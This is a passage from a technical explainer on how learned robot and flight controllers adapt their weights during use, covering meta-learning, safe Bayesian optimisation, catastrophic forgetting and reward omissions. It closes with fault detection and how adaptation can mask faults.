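Most methods that update a policy's weights, w, make actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and less likely if they turned out worse. The basic policy-gradient update after one action is

w ← w + α δ_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)

The gradient ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) is the direction in weight space that makes action a_t more likely in state s_t. The step size α sets how far the weights move, and δ_t measures the surprise. A second network, the critic, supplies the expectation. It estimates V(s), the return to expect from state s onwards, so that

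δ_t = r_{t+1} + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Suppose the critic estimates a return of 10 from the drone's current state. The drone tilts forward, receives a reward of 1 and reaches a state with an estimated return of 9.5. With γ = 1, the surprise is 1 + 9.5 − 10 = 0.5, and the update makes that tilt more likely. If the new state's estimate had been 8.5, the surprise would have been −0.5 and the update would have made the tilt less likely. The critic uses the same number to adjust its estimates so that future surprises are smaller. Engineers call this an actor-critic method because the policy chooses the actions and the critic evaluates them.

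If the critic is accurate and the steps are small, these updates raise the expected return on average, but any single update may lower it. The policy also has to vary its actions, because actions it never takes produce no data. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used version of this method, limits how much changing an action's probability can improve the training objective in one round of updates.

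Ordinary updates can need a great deal of data. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), published in 2017, tried to reduce this by choosing better starting weights. Zhang, Tei and colleagues (2021), in *A Meta Reinforcement Learning-based Approach for Self-Adaptive System*, write the idea as a problem with two levels. If L_i(w) is the loss under conditions i, such as the negative of the return, one update for those conditions gives

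w′_i = w − α∇L_i(w)

and MAML looks for the w that minimises the average of L_i(w′_i) over many conditions. Ordinary training would minimise the average of L_i(w). The difference is that MAML judges the weights after the update, so the starting policy can be mediocre everywhere as long as a little data makes it good. For a drone, this is a drawback, because it is already in the air while it collects that data.

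The 2021 method, MeRAP, places this procedure inside a monitor-analyse-plan-execute loop. In its worked example, a mobile robot must cross a building. Three patterns of blocked locations, two motor speeds and three destinations give 18 models for training. When the real building differs from all 18 models, the robot updates its weights from what it encounters. In a case study, replanning took 0.63 per cent of the time that a method without meta-learning needed, excluding the offline training, where MeRAP does most of its computation. MeRAP found the best policy in most cases.

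### Ten minutes of training in shoes

A more recent approach starts from an ordinary simulation-trained policy and changes only a small part of it. In *SHOES*, Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka (2026) fitted human shoes to a Unitree Go2, the four-legged robot used in several of the earlier experiments. The shoes changed the shape, weight and grip of the feet, and the robot moved much more slowly under the policy trained for bare feet, especially when walking backwards.

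The researchers froze the policy's roughly 190,000 weights and added about 5,600 trainable ones in two places. A small network adjusts the values inside the policy based on the robot's current observations, multiplying each value by 0.5 to 1.5 and shifting it by at most 0.5. A linear correction then adjusts the 12 joint commands. Both additions start with no effect, so the robot begins training with exactly its old gait.

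Random speed commands could have sent the robot into a wall, so a separate component, SafeBox, picked random points inside a rectangle of 3 by 2 metres and commanded the robot to walk towards each one, slowing down as it approached. The robot never left the rectangle or damaged itself, and the operator never needed the emergency stop. Training took 30,000 steps at 50 steps per second, which is ten minutes of walking.

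The researchers then commanded the robot to walk backwards at 0.30 metres per second:

| Robot | Policy | Speed reached |
|---|---|---|
| In shoes | Original | 0.10 m/s |
| In shoes | After ten minutes of training | 0.25 m/s |
| Barefoot | Original | 0.15 m/s |

After training, the robot in shoes therefore performed better than the original policy had on the body it was designed for. Tsuruhara and colleagues suggest that training on the real robot also corrected some of the simulator's errors. If so, the same ten minutes of training produced both self-adaptation, by compensating for the shoes, and self-optimisation, by narrowing a gap between the simulator and the real robot that predated the shoes.

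There is little evidence for the second part. The test did not include a barefoot robot with ten minutes of its own training, so it is unclear whether the shoes themselves helped once the policy could use them. The test also covered only one command, which the researchers chose because the shoes had done the most harm there in simulation.

Most of the other results come from simulation. Across 24 combinations of speed and direction, the robot in flat shoes reached on average 67 per cent of the barefoot robot's speed before training and 93.5 per cent afterwards. Training only the inner network gave 78.7 per cent, and training only the linear correction gave 65.1 per cent, slightly worse than no training. The researchers also tried four stranger types of footwear, including skates and wooden sandals with one or two teeth. With these, updating all the policy's weights for the same 30,000 steps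 gave 97.8 per cent, while training only the small additions gave 107.3 per cent. Training fewer weights seems to help when there is so little data.

The main practical limit is that training on the real Go2 has to stop after every fall until a person picks the robot up, whereas a simulator can put it back on its feet instantly. With the stranger footwear, the simulated robot fell in 55 per cent of runs before training and 6 per cent afterwards. The method is therefore least practical on hardware for the changes that disturb the robot most.

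### Learning to fly from random weights

Some flight-control research starts without a pre-trained policy. Li and van Kampen (2025), in *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control*, simulate a 204 kg vehicle flying at about 950 metres per second. The controller starts with small random weights and must make the angle of attack (the angle at which the vehicle meets the air) follow a changing target. Training takes about 15 seconds of simulated flight.

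The controller manages this speed partly because its networks are tiny, with seven hidden units each, and partly because it also learns a simple local model of the vehicle:

Δx(k+1) ≈ Δx(k) + T[F Δx(k) + G Δu(k)]

Here, Δx is the latest change in the vehicle's state, Δu is the latest change in the control surface, and T is the time between samples. The controller re-estimates the coefficients F and G from recent data at every step, with G giving the effect of the controls. The critic estimates future cost rather than future reward, and the actor changes its weights to reduce c(k) + γV(k+1), the current cost plus the discounted predicted future cost.

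The actor relies on G to determine which way to change the control surface. If the estimate of G has the wrong sign, the updates push the policy in the wrong direction. In the simulations, the estimates settled with the correct signs after about three seconds.

Li and van Kampen prove that the errors in the actor's and critic's weights eventually stay within a fixed bound. The proof rests on several assumptions:

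- The sensors measure the complete state without noise.
- The vehicle's dynamics hardly change between one sample and the next.
- The vehicle keeps moving enough for the data to remain informative, a condition known as persistent excitation.
- The estimate of G eventually has the correct sign.
- The weights that the controller is looking for are bounded, and the learning rates stay below limits that depend on the signals during flight.

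Real sensors violate the first assumption, and persistent excitation conflicts with steady flight. In the simulation, the target angle swung by 10 degrees in each direction every ten seconds, and a small extra wobble of the control surface kept the data informative at the start. An aircraft in level cruise would produce far less informative data. Li and van Kampen also acknowledge that the learning-rate limits are difficult to check for the controller they simulated, which has two actors in sequence and, in one version, a filter between them. The proof also assumes that one penalty weight is constant, but this controller adjusts it in flight.

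Even if every assumption held, the proof would bound the errors in the weights but not the motion of the aircraft, so a controller could still exceed a safe angle of attack while learning. The researchers warn that a random starting policy can make the aircraft oscillate, and they recommend starting from a safe policy trained offline.

Their robustness test also does not show how well the method adapts to changes in the vehicle, because they froze the weights after 40 seconds of learning, before changing the aerodynamic coefficients by up to 30 per cent. The controller still followed its target, which shows that the learned policy was robust.

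### Keeping what the policy already knew

Updating a neural network for one set of conditions can damage its performance in others. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because the same weights affect the network's output in many states. Suppose the delivery drone carries heavy parcels for a week and updates its weights after each flight. Every update favours more throttle, and none of the new data comes from flying empty. When the drone next takes off without a parcel, it may climb too fast, although it handled empty flights well a week earlier.

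One remedy is replay, in which the controller stores some old experience and mixes it into each update. The old data have to cover the conditions that matter, and storing them takes memory. Replay is less well suited to basic policy-gradient methods, because their update assumes that the data come from the current policy.

Another remedy makes important weights harder to move. Elastic weight consolidation, also from 2017, adds a penalty to the new loss:

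L(w) = L_new(w) + Σ h_i (w_i − w_i,old)²

The number h_i estimates how much the earlier tasks depend on weight i. For a single weight with an old value of 1.0 and a new loss of (w − 1.5)², adding the penalty h(w − 1)² puts the minimum at (1.5 + h)/(1 + h). With h = 1, the weight moves halfway, to 1.25, and with h = 9 it moves only to 1.05. The larger h protects the old behaviour well but allows little adaptation, so the designer has to decide how much adaptation to give up for that protection.

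Freezing the original policy avoids that compromise. Tsuruhara and colleagues' robot can return to its barefoot gait by switching off the additions, and it can keep a separate small set of additions for each kind of footwear. The set in use must then match the current footwear. If the robot had to identify the footwear itself, it would face the same identification problems that affect estimates from history, and using the wrong set could be worse than using none.

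Even with these remedies, engineers need to test whether the network has retained what it learned earlier, ideally in simulation before deploying the new weights. Networks that train for a long time can also lose some of their ability to learn, which is a separate problem from forgetting.

### Trying new settings above a safety floor

When only a few settings have to change, the controller can model how each one affects performance. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results of the settings tried so far. The model predicts how any untried setting will perform, with a margin of uncertainty that grows with distance from the settings already tried. The standard version tries whichever setting looks most promising, even if it might perform very badly.

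Safe Bayesian optimisation adds a floor. It tries a setting only if the lower end of the predicted range is at or above the lowest acceptable performance. Suppose the drone's performance runs from 0 to 1 and the safety floor is 0.70:

| Candidate gain | Prediction | Lower end | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 ± 0.10 | 0.75 | Yes |
| B | 0.95 ± 0.30 | 0.65 | No |

Gain B has the better prediction, but the drone is not allowed to try it yet. It can try A and then other gains between A and B, and each test makes the prediction for B more certain. If B's prediction becomes 0.92 ± 0.15, its lower end rises to 0.77 and the drone is allowed to test it. The method therefore needs at least one setting that engineers already know to be safe, and it extends the safe region outwards from there. If a band of dangerous gains separates A from B, the method may never reach B, even if B is better.

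If the uncertainty range extends two standard deviations either side of the prediction and errors follow a normal distribution, a setting whose range ends exactly at the floor has about a 2.3 per cent chance of falling below it. Over 50 such independent trials, the chance of at least one failure is about two in three. Methods that offer a guarantee for the whole sequence of trials therefore use wider ranges, which slows the search.

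The guarantee also depends on the model's assumptions that performance changes smoothly with the setting and that c stays the same. If the drone picks up a heavier parcel, its earlier measurements may no longer apply, and a gain that scored 0.85 last week may be dangerous. One solution is to add the parcel's weight as an input to the model. A score for a whole flight can also hide a dangerous moment, so the floor should apply to something like the smallest distance to an obstacle as well as to the average tracking error.

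In 2016, Felix Berkenkamp, Angela Schoellig and Andreas Krause successfully used this approach to tune a controller on a physical quadrotor, starting from gains that were safe but performed poorly. The approach becomes much harder to use as the number of settings grows, and it would not be practical for adjusting the 190,000 weights of a walking policy.

### Reusing old settings when the workload changes

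Software often has more settings than a flight controller but can recover more easily from a bad trial. A database or video encoder may have 10 to 30 options, and the best combination depends on the kind and amount of work arriving. Restarting the search every time this workload changes discards what the system has learned, but reusing old settings can lead the search in the wrong direction.

Ye, Chen and Li (2025), in *Distilled Lifelong Self-Adaptation for Configurable Systems*, address this choice with DLiSA, a method that uses an evolutionary algorithm rather than reinforcement learning. The algorithm keeps a population of 20 configurations, combines and alters the better ones, and measures the results. DLiSA runs in a monitor-analyse-plan-execute loop, and its analysis step makes two decisions whenever a new workload arrives.

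DLiSA first checks whether old configurations are worth reusing. For each pair of successive past workloads, it takes the configurations measured under both and compares them two at a time. The similarity of the workloads is the fraction of these comparisons in which the same configuration was faster under both. If configurations A, B and C ranked in that order under one workload and A, C, B under the next, two of the three comparisons agree and the similarity is 0.67. DLiSA reuses old configurations if the average similarity is at least 0.3, and otherwise starts from random ones. This average covers only past workloads, so it cannot show whether the new workload is unlike all of them.

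It then decides which configurations to reuse. The candidates are the best ones from every past workload, each with the weight

weight = (number of past workloads that kept it + position of the latest one that did) / (number of past workloads)

After four workloads, a configuration that survived three of them, including the fourth, has a weight of (3 + 4)/4 = 1.75. One that survived only the first has a weight of 0.5. DLiSA picks configurations at random, with higher-weighted ones more likely to be picked, so some variety remains.

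Ye and colleagues compared DLiSA with four other methods on nine programs, each with 6 to 13 workloads, and allowed 80 measurements per workload. DLiSA ranked first or joint first in 69 of 93 cases. The next best method, which always reuses everything from the latest workload, did so in 33. DLiSA's largest improvement was a factor of 2.29, for a file compressor, over a method that starts from scratch every time. Over the best other method in that case, the factor was about 1.4. For programs whose best settings hardly changed between workloads, simple reuse did about as well as DLiSA.

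The DLiSA experiments used stored measurements instead of running programs, so bad configurations slowed down no real users, and each new workload began only after the search for the previous one had finished. A live database would have neither advantage unless the trials ran on an accurate copy of it. That copy would also be the only protection against harmful settings, because DLiSA does not enforce a minimum safe level of performance.

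### Improving the learning rule itself

The learning rule determines how well all the weight updates work, and it too can improve with experience. Let η stand for its parameters, such as the step size or the discount factor. The weights after an update, w′, depend on η, so it is possible to calculate how a small change in η would have affected the return of the updated policy:

η ← η + β (∂w′/∂η)ᵀ ∇J(w′)

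This is the meta-gradient, and β is its step size. For example, η can be the step size α. The update is then w′ = w + αg, where g is the gradient before the update, and the derivative of J(w′) with respect to α is g′·g, where g′ is the gradient afterwards. If the two gradients point the same way, the update stopped too early and α should increase, but if they point in opposite directions, the update overshot and α should decrease. For a single weight with g = 2, a g′ of 1.5 gives a product of 3, so α increases, while a g′ of −0.5 gives −1, so α decreases.

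*Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced a meta-gradient approach to adjusting parameters such as the discount factor during training. This suits self-optimisation because the learning rule becomes better adapted to the agent's environment. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) instead aimed to find general rules that would work for many agents and environments.

The best-known result of that second line of work appeared in *Nature* in 2025. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe on the project's page, *disco rl*, how Google DeepMind replaced the hand-written loss function with a neural network called the meta-network. It receives an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent's weights should change. The meta-network began with random weights, so its first learning rules were useless. A large population of agents then learned with it,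 each in its own environment, and meta-gradients adjusted the meta-network to improve the agents' performance. The agents also produced extra outputs with no assigned meaning, and some of these came to predict large rewards.

Oh and colleagues found one learning rule using 57 Atari games and tested it on two other collections of game-like environments. They found a second rule using 103 environments and tested both rules on three further games, including the puzzle game Sokoban and the dungeon game NetHack. They report that the rules beat or matched the best existing algorithms on several difficult benchmarks, and that adding more varied training environments made the rules stronger. These results are strong evidence that an automated process can design a good learning rule.

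Using meta-gradients to discover an update rule is not yet self-optimisation during use, because the rule stays fixed once the search ends. A robot could use a discovered rule to update its weights, but the search needed hundreds of agents running in parallel, all failing repeatedly without doing harm. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that researchers had rarely compared the ways of finding such rules, so it is hard to say whether meta-gradients are the best choice.

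### Where the methods have run

| Method | What changes | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Tsuruhara and colleagues, walking in shoes | About 5,600 added weights | Simulation and one type of physical robot |
| Li and van Kampen, adaptive-critic flight | All weights of small networks | Simulation |
| Safe Bayesian optimisation | A few gains | A physical quadrotor in experiments |
| Ye and colleagues, DLiSA | 10 to 33 software options | Stored measurements of real programs |
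| Oh and colleagues, discovered rules | The learning rule | Games and simulated environments |

None of these tests took place in a machine in routine service. The physical tests in the table lasted minutes or hours with engineers present, so they provide little evidence about what happens to a robot that updates its weights every day for a year. Online learning is common in commercial software where a bad trial does little harm, for instance when a website chooses which advertisement or news item to show.

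### What experiments cost

Every method here has to try changes whose results are uncertain, and in a live system those changes affect the service while people are using it. *Feature-Model-Guided Online Learning for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Quinton and colleagues, 2019) describes a web application that switches features on and off to keep its response time below half a second. A random trial might switch on every optional feature during a surge in visitors, which would slow responses further. Ten independent on/off features give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so random search can take a long time to find a good one.

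Metzger and colleagues use what developers already know about how the features are related to guide the search, so that it tries related features together instead of jumping between unrelated ones. In tests based on four real systems, this shortened learning by only 7.2 per cent on average. The gain was larger, 64.6 per cent, after developers had added or removed features, because the method tried new combinations first and dropped those that no longer existed. For a system that manages cloud computers, they estimate that faster learning would save 12 per cent of the energy.

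Confirming a small improvement takes many trials. Suppose the return of each drone flight varies with a standard deviation of 0.10, and new weights raise the average by 0.02. The standard error of the difference between two averages of n flights is 0.10 × √(2/n). The improvement is twice that error when n is 200, so the comparison takes 200 flights with the old weights and 200 with the new ones. If the experiments needed to find the new weights lower the return by an average of 0.05 per flight over another 200 flights, the total loss is 10, and the drone needs 500 more flights to recover it. The drone may never recover that loss if the season changes first.

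Weight updates take time, which limits their use for adaptation. Ten minutes of training is short for reinforcement learning, but a drone cannot spend ten minutes below J_min. Weight updates therefore help after a change only if the existing controller can already keep the machine safe, perhaps by inferring the new conditions without changing its weights. The updates can then improve on that first response over the following minutes or days.

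### What the reward leaves out

The final step in the procedure is to check whether the return has risen, and this check is only as accurate as the reward. A simulator can calculate any reward exactly, but a real robot has to measure it. Tsuruhara and colleagues' policy does not need the robot's speed as an input, but the reward depended on it, so the robot carried a tracking camera during training. If the camera had overestimated the speed in some gaits, the training would have favoured those gaits.

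Quantities that the reward omits can get worse during adaptation, as happened with the same robot. Its original training in simulation used 15 reward terms, including penalties for slipping feet and jerky commands. When the researchers kept these terms during training with the shoes, the policy tended to stand still or walk very cautiously, which avoided most of the penalties, so they rewarded only the accuracy of its speed and turning. With the four stranger kinds of footwear, speed improved and falls became rarer, but the measure of jerky commands rose from 0.725 to 0.790. That increase is small, and ten minutes of training may be too short for much harm, but the same reward would not discourage further increases if the policy kept learning for months.

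In the flight simulations, the omission had a larger effect. The older method that Li and van Kampen used for comparison penalised tracking error and, very slightly, control effort. It learned to swing the controls between their limits in response to tiny errors, which would wear out a real actuator. The researchers added a penalty on the change between successive commands, with a weight λ that adjusts itself:

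λ ← max(0, λ + κ(g − ε))

Here, g measures the change in the command, ε is the permitted amount and κ sets how fast λ responds. The penalty grows when commands are too abrupt and shrinks when they are smoother than necessary, so engineers can specify a limit in physical terms instead of guessing a weight. After about 15 seconds of learning, the controls stayed within 6 degrees of neutral, although the actuator allowed 20.

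The result still depended heavily on κ. The researchers ran three versions whose κ values for one of the two actors differed by little more than two per cent, yet their average tracking errors in the later robustness test differed almost sixfold. The worst version had a very strict penalty, which made the controls too sluggish to follow quick manoeuvres.

Engineers can add a term or a limit only for effects that they have thought of and can measure. Suppose the delivery drone's reward counts delivery time and energy but not motor temperature. If the policy finds a faster climb that overheats the motors, the update will look like an improvement in every check of the return until a motor fails. Engineers could detect the problem by recording motor temperature separately, even without adding it to the reward. They could just as easily overlook the drone's spare thrust, because it adds nothing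 to the reward on an ordinary flight.

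## Detecting faults, and how adaptation can hide them

The return often falls too late to warn of a failing motor, so fault detection compares the machine with a model of its healthy behaviour. The controller predicts what the sensors should read, subtracts the prediction from the measurement, adds up the differences over time, and raises an alarm when they provide enough evidence of a fault.

### From prediction to alarm

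The model receives the same commands as the machine. Its small errors would build up if it ran alone, so engineers let each new measurement correct it. Lan (2017), in *Robust model-based fault estimation and fault-tolerant control*, writes such a corrected model, called an observer, as

dx̂/dt = Ax̂ + Bu + L(y − ŷ)

Here, x̂ is the estimated state, u the command, y the measurement and ŷ = Cx̂ the predicted measurement. A describes how the state changes by itself, B describes how commands change it, and L sets the strength of the correction. The residual is r = y − ŷ.

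Suppose the real machine also has a fault f, and let Δ stand for everything the model leaves out, such as gusts or an inaccurate drag figure. The error in the estimated state, ε = x − x̂, then follows

dε/dt = (A − LC)ε + Ff + Δ

and the residual is Cε. Without a fault or model error, the residual dies away to zero. But f and Δ enter the equation in the same way, so a gust can move the residual just as a weak motor does. Choosing L well makes the residual more sensitive to likely faults than to likely disturbances, but it cannot remove Δ.

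One large residual is therefore weak evidence. The cumulative-sum rule, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, adds up the evidence:

g(k) = max(0, g(k−1) + s(k))

The score s(k) is positive when the latest residual fits a fault better than it fits a healthy machine, and negative otherwise. The alarm sounds when g exceeds a threshold h. Because g cannot go below zero, a long healthy period cannot drive it so low that a later fault takes longer to detect.

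Suppose the residual of a healthy drone varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a fault shifts its average to 1. The best score is then s = r − 0.5. It averages −0.5 in a healthy drone and +0.5 in a faulty one, so the alarm takes about 2h steps to sound after a fault. If the noise is independent from step to step, the average time to a false alarm is at least e^h steps. At 50 steps per second, this gives:

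| Threshold h | Average delay after a fault | Average time to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 s | at least 3 s |
| 10 | 0.4 s | at least 7 min |
| 15 | 0.6 s | at least 18 h |

The delay grows in proportion to h, while the time to a false alarm grows exponentially with h. Accepting a slightly later alarm therefore makes false alarms much rarer, provided T_max allows for the delay. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) describes the mathematician Gary Lorden's formulation, in which the measure of a rule is its average delay in the worst case. By that measure, the cumulative sum is the best possible rule for a given rate of false alarms.

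The result assumes that engineers know the size of the shift. If a fault moves the average residual to only 0.5, the average score is zero and the alarm depends on chance. Real noise is also rarely independent, since one gust lasts for many steps, so engineers usually have to set the alarm threshold h from recorded flights.

### Detectors for learned policies

A learned policy can also fail because it meets situations that its training did not cover. One way to detect this is to train several networks, an ensemble, on the same data from different random starting weights. Each might predict the drone's next state or the expected return. If f_i is the prediction of network i and f̄ is the average of all N, their disagreement is

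D = (1/N) Σ (f_i − f̄)²

The networks' predictions tend to differ more where they had less training data. If five networks predict climb rates between 0.9 and 1.1 metres per second, the training data probably covered the situation well, but it probably didn't if the predictions range from −0.4 to 2.3. An ensemble of N networks needs about N times the computation of one network. Networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong answer.

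Another kind of detector examines the observations directly. If m is the average observation in training and Σ describes how the readings vary together, the distance

d² = (o − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (o − m)

is large when observation o is unusual. It can pick out an odd combination of ordinary readings, such as high throttle with no climb. Domain randomisation makes this harder, because a policy that trained with heavy parcels and weak motors has already met that combination.

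Faults can also occur in familiar states. A drone hovering on a weak motor can have an ordinary tilt, speed and height, so the ensemble's predictions agree even though the residual shows that the drone is not responding normally to its commands. A controller can apply the cumulative-sum rule to both the ensemble's disagreement and the residual, with a separate threshold for each.

Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026), in *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, tested a simple unfamiliarity detector on a frozen walking policy in a simulated Unitree Go2. The detector counted sensor readings more than two standard deviations from their healthy value at the same point in the stride. They set its threshold at the highest count in healthy runs, some of which included noise and pushes. It never raised an alarm in 640 runs with sensor faults, but they did not try other thresholds.

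Their own method did much better. It approximates the policy as a regular gait plus corrections, each the sum of contributions from individual sensors. An alarm sounds when too many corrections are abnormal for that point in the stride. It sounded in 454 of the 640 faulty runs and in none of the 64 healthy ones, although pushes and noise kept the robot from walking properly in 29 of the healthy runs. Almost all the alarms came 5.5 seconds into the run, the earliest time the method allowed. Every fault was present from the start, so the test did not measure how quickly the method detects a fault that begins in mid-walk.

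### Telling a changed environment from a broken part or a worse policy

After an alarm, the controller has to identify what changed, because the right response depends on the cause. It should adapt to a headwind, rely less on a weak motor, and restore the earlier weights after a bad weight update.

The residual helps distinguish faults in the policy from faults elsewhere. The healthy model receives the same commands that the policy sent, so bad commands can degrade the flight without producing a residual. If performance has dropped but the residual is still small, the body and surroundings are behaving as modelled, and the policy is the likely cause.

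Li, Li and Chen (2025) apply this reasoning in *AURORA* to conventional controllers built on simplified models. Their system attributes a problem to the controller when the tracking error exceeds 10 per cent, the model's error is below 5 per cent, and either the actuators are near their limits or the stability margins are poor. It attributes a problem to drifting physical parameters when the model's error exceeds 15 per cent and keeps rising while the motion stays within the range of patterns that the model can represent. A third category covers motion outside that range. When the researchers injected known problems into five systems, the method chose the right category 91 per cent of the time.

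A headwind and a weak motor both produce a residual, so the controller has to use the residual's pattern to tell them apart. Suppose a headwind reduces the output by 2 units whatever the command, while a motor fault reduces it by 20 per cent. At a command of 10, both losses are 2, but at a command of 5, the wind still reduces the output by 2 and the fault by only 1. This comparison works only if the command varies. The controller can also check whether the loss always points towards the same corner of the drone and whether it persists in calm air.

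Feedback makes the faulty part harder to locate, as McNabb and Qin show in *Fault Diagnosis in the Feedback-Invariant Subspace of Closed-Loop Systems*. In a four-motor drone, for example, one weak motor leads the controller to change the commands to all four, so all four motor currents look unusual. McNabb and Qin restrict diagnosis to the part of the output that feedback does not affect.

The walking robot had a similar problem. Ziegler and colleagues first ranked sensors by how abnormal their readings were, but this put the faulty sensor at the top for only 8 of 37 faults. A bad sensor presumably makes the robot move strangely, which makes the healthy sensors' readings abnormal too. Ranking sensors by how much they contributed to the abnormal corrections identified the faulty sensor for 27 of the 37. The researchers had chosen ten of the faults after seeing the method's early test results,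 but it also identified 19 of the other 27. A different approximation of the policy, built from decision trees, predicted its actions on a healthy robot equally well but identified only five faults. A model's accuracy on a healthy robot is therefore a poor guide to how well it will diagnose a faulty one.

### A worked example of masking

When a controller corrects an error, it can also hide the fault that caused it. Suppose the output equals the command u multiplied by the actuator's effectiveness e, and the target is 10. A healthy actuator has e = 1, so the command is 10. The command cannot exceed 13, and an alarm sounds after three successive errors above 1.

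Now e falls to 0.8. A fixed controller keeps sending 10 and gets 8, so the error stays at 2 and the alarm sounds at the third reading. An adapting controller adds half of each error to the next command:

| Reading | Command | Output | Error | Residual (output − command) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 8.00 | 2.00 | −2.00 |
| 2 | 11.00 | 8.80 | 1.20 | −2.20 |
| 3 | 11.60 | 9.28 | 0.72 | −2.32 |
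| 4 | 11.96 | 9.57 | 0.43 | −2.39 |
| Eventually | 12.50 | 10.00 | 0.00 | −2.50 |

Only two errors exceed 1, so the alarm never sounds. A cumulative sum of the errors, g, may also miss the fault. If each reading's score is the error minus 0.5 and the threshold is 3, g peaks at 2.42 under the adapting controller but reaches 4.5 by the third reading under the fixed one.

The output is back on target, but the command has risen to 12.5 and only 0.5 remains in reserve. If e then falls to 0.6, the target requires a command of 16.7. The controller can send only 13, which gives an output of 7.8 and a lasting error of 2.2. The alarm sounds only now, after the controller has run out of capacity. Adaptation improved the output after both faults, since the fixed controller would have produced only 6 after the second, but the fixed controller would have set off the alarm at the first fault, while there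 was still time to land.

Gradual wear is even harder to detect from the error. If e falls from 1 to 0.8 in steps of 0.001, the adapting controller keeps the error at about 0.03 or less, which is too small to trigger any practical alarm on the error.

The residual, shown in the last column of the table, still reveals the fault after the controller adapts. It is the difference between the output and what a healthy actuator would have produced from the same command, and it grows as the controller compensates. Masking is certain to affect alarms based on tracking error or return, but it may also affect the residual if the model of the healthy actuator is poor.

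In *Diagnosis of fault modes masked by control loops*, Sconyers, Lee and colleagues (2013) studied fault masking on a simulated autonomous hovercraft. They warn that feedback can mask severe faults while compensating for ordinary disturbances, which can lead to late detection, wasted fuel and loss of control.

### How control and diagnosis affect each other

Control engineers recognised the conflict long before learned policies became common. In *An Integrated Approach to Controls and Diagnostics*, Nett, Jacobson and Miller (1988) argued that engineers should design the controller and the fault detector together because the two interact in operation. Their four-parameter controller has two inputs and two outputs, one for commands and one for a diagnostic signal. They used it to set out the trade-offs that no choice of parameters can avoid.

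Jacques, Hamelin and colleagues, in *Joint Synthesis of Control and Fault Detection Algorithms*, measured such a trade-off. A controller should make the output insensitive to faults, while a detector needs a signal that is sensitive to them. They calculate the smallest fault that the detector is sure to notice:

f_min = 2 × (largest effect of disturbances on the residual) / (smallest effect of a fault of size one)

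The factor of 2 arises because the threshold has to equal the largest effect that disturbances alone can have. If that effect is 0.5, a fault may need an effect of 1 to be detected, because it has to cancel an opposing disturbance of 0.5 and still reach the threshold of 0.5.

Jacques and colleagues then chose the controller that minimises J_c + γf_min, where J_c measures how poor the control is and γ sets the weight given to detection. They tested this on randomly chosen simulated systems whose models could be wrong by up to 20 per cent. Increasing γ lowered f_min, so smaller faults could be detected, but it made control worse. With J_c and f_min both scaled from 0 to 1, they found γ = 1 a satisfactory compromise.

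In the same work, however, joint design brought no benefit when the controller accumulated past errors and had as many commands as outputs, because the controller's settings then did not affect the steady residual. In the worked example, which is a system of this kind, the controller ends at a command of 12.5 and a residual of −2.5 whether it adds half or a quarter of each error.

Stoustrup, Grimble and Niemann (1997), in *Design of Integrated Systems for the Control and Detection of Actuator/Sensor Faults*, proved that engineers can optimise control and detection separately, without losing quality in either, if they have a good model of the machine. They have to design the two together when the model is poor. Engineers often turn to reinforcement learning because the machine is hard to model, so learned controllers are likely to need joint design more often than conventional ones.

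Fault estimation and control affect each other once the controller acts on the diagnosis. Suppose a gust briefly reduces a healthy machine's output from 10 to 9. A fault estimator may conclude that e is 0.9, and the controller then raises the command to 10/0.9 = 11.1. When the gust ends, the output overshoots to 11.1. Model errors have led to a wrong fault estimate, which has caused a control error, and the estimator's next data come from the altered commands. Lan calls this a bi-directional robustness interaction.

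The consequences can be worse if the controller switches between ready-made control rules, one for each known fault. Lan shows that after a wrong diagnosis, the chosen rule may fail to stabilise the machine, even though every rule works for its own fault. Lan considers it very difficult or impossible to design such a system in a single procedure, because it combines on/off decisions with unknown delays. Lan's controller instead uses a continuous estimate of the fault's size, and for linear systems, Lan calculates the estimator and controller in one optimisation. This approach requires a mathematical model with known limits on its errors, which engineers seldom have for a neural network policy.

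### Evidence from learned policies

Researchers have published very few direct tests of masking in learned policies. Many studies measure how well a policy compensates for a fault, but not whether an alarm would still detect it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026) finds that some policies receive fault information from a separate estimator while others adapt without one. *Fault-Tolerant Control of Degrading Systems with On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents the lack of fault detection as an advantage. Its controller for an aircraft's fuel tanks keeps learning as the valves and other parts degrade.

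In *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL*, Castan and Olivarez-Mendez (2026) come closest to testing masking directly, though they were not studying it. They simulated a floating robot with eight thrusters that had to reach a point and stay within 5 cm of it. During training, the critic received the true condition of every thruster, but the policy never did.

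With one thruster dead, the trained policy still succeeded in every run. Its average final error was 0.059 cm, compared with 0.055 cm for a healthy robot, and this difference was smaller than the variation between repeated training runs. An alarm based on success or final position would have had almost nothing to detect. Success fell to 70.2 per cent with four faulty thrusters and to 52.2 per cent with four dead ones. The robot could therefore lose its first thruster without visible effect and have less capacity for later failures. The researchers did not run an alarm or report the thruster commands, where the fault might have been obvious.

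In this case, engineers could not simply read the fault from inside the policy either. A version without memory still succeeded in 66.4 per cent of runs with four faulty thrusters, so most of the compensation came from the trained weights rather than from an estimate formed during the run. When the researchers gave the policy an added, readable estimate of each thruster's condition, success was 11 percentage points lower.

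### Monitoring effort and estimated conditions

The simplest remedy is to monitor the command as well as the error. In the worked example, an alarm triggered by three successive commands above 12 goes off at the seventh reading, before the second fault. Dividing output by command gives e = 0.8 at the first reading, though with noisy sensors the controller would have to average several readings.

To detect gradual wear, engineers can compare the throttle needed to hover with the same parcel from week to week. But heavy parcels, thin air and headwinds also raise the throttle, so monitoring throttle alone will produce false alarms. Weighing each parcel before take-off removes the first of these causes but adds another sensor that can fail.

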